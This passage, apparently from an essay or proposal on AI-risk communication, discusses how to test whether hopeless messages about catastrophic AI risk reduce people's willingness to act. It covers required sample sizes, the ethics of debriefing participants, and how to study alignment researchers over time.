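For instance, suppose that when the stated risk is moderate, 25% of people act after the hopeful message and 22% after the hopeless one, while at near-certain risk the figures are 26% and 15%. The hopeless message lowers action by three percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, a difference of eight points. If the drop were the same in both cases, speakers could state a high risk without increasing the harm from hopelessness.

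Answering the second question takes many more people. If about a quarter of participants would act after a hopeful message, researchers would need roughly 2,200 people across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of five percentage points. They would need about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting extra damage of five points. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 in three countries for a survey experiment on AI and automation.

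Ethics would be a harder problem than cost, because a hopeless message could distress participants as badly as Yudkowsky's 2022 post distressed some of its readers. Researchers should tell participants soon afterward that other experts disagree and that the messages were written for a study. But after that debriefing, researchers could no longer measure whether the hopeless message would have worn participants down over the following month. A partial solution is to use passages from public interviews and follow people who would probably have come across them anyway.

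An experiment on the public also wouldn't show how fatalistic messages affect alignment researchers. There are too few alignment researchers to fill groups of this size, and most already know the forecast. A study could instead follow the same researchers for a year or two and record how much they work on the problem as their view of the odds changes, but it would have to rule out the possibility that tiredness was making them pessimistic.
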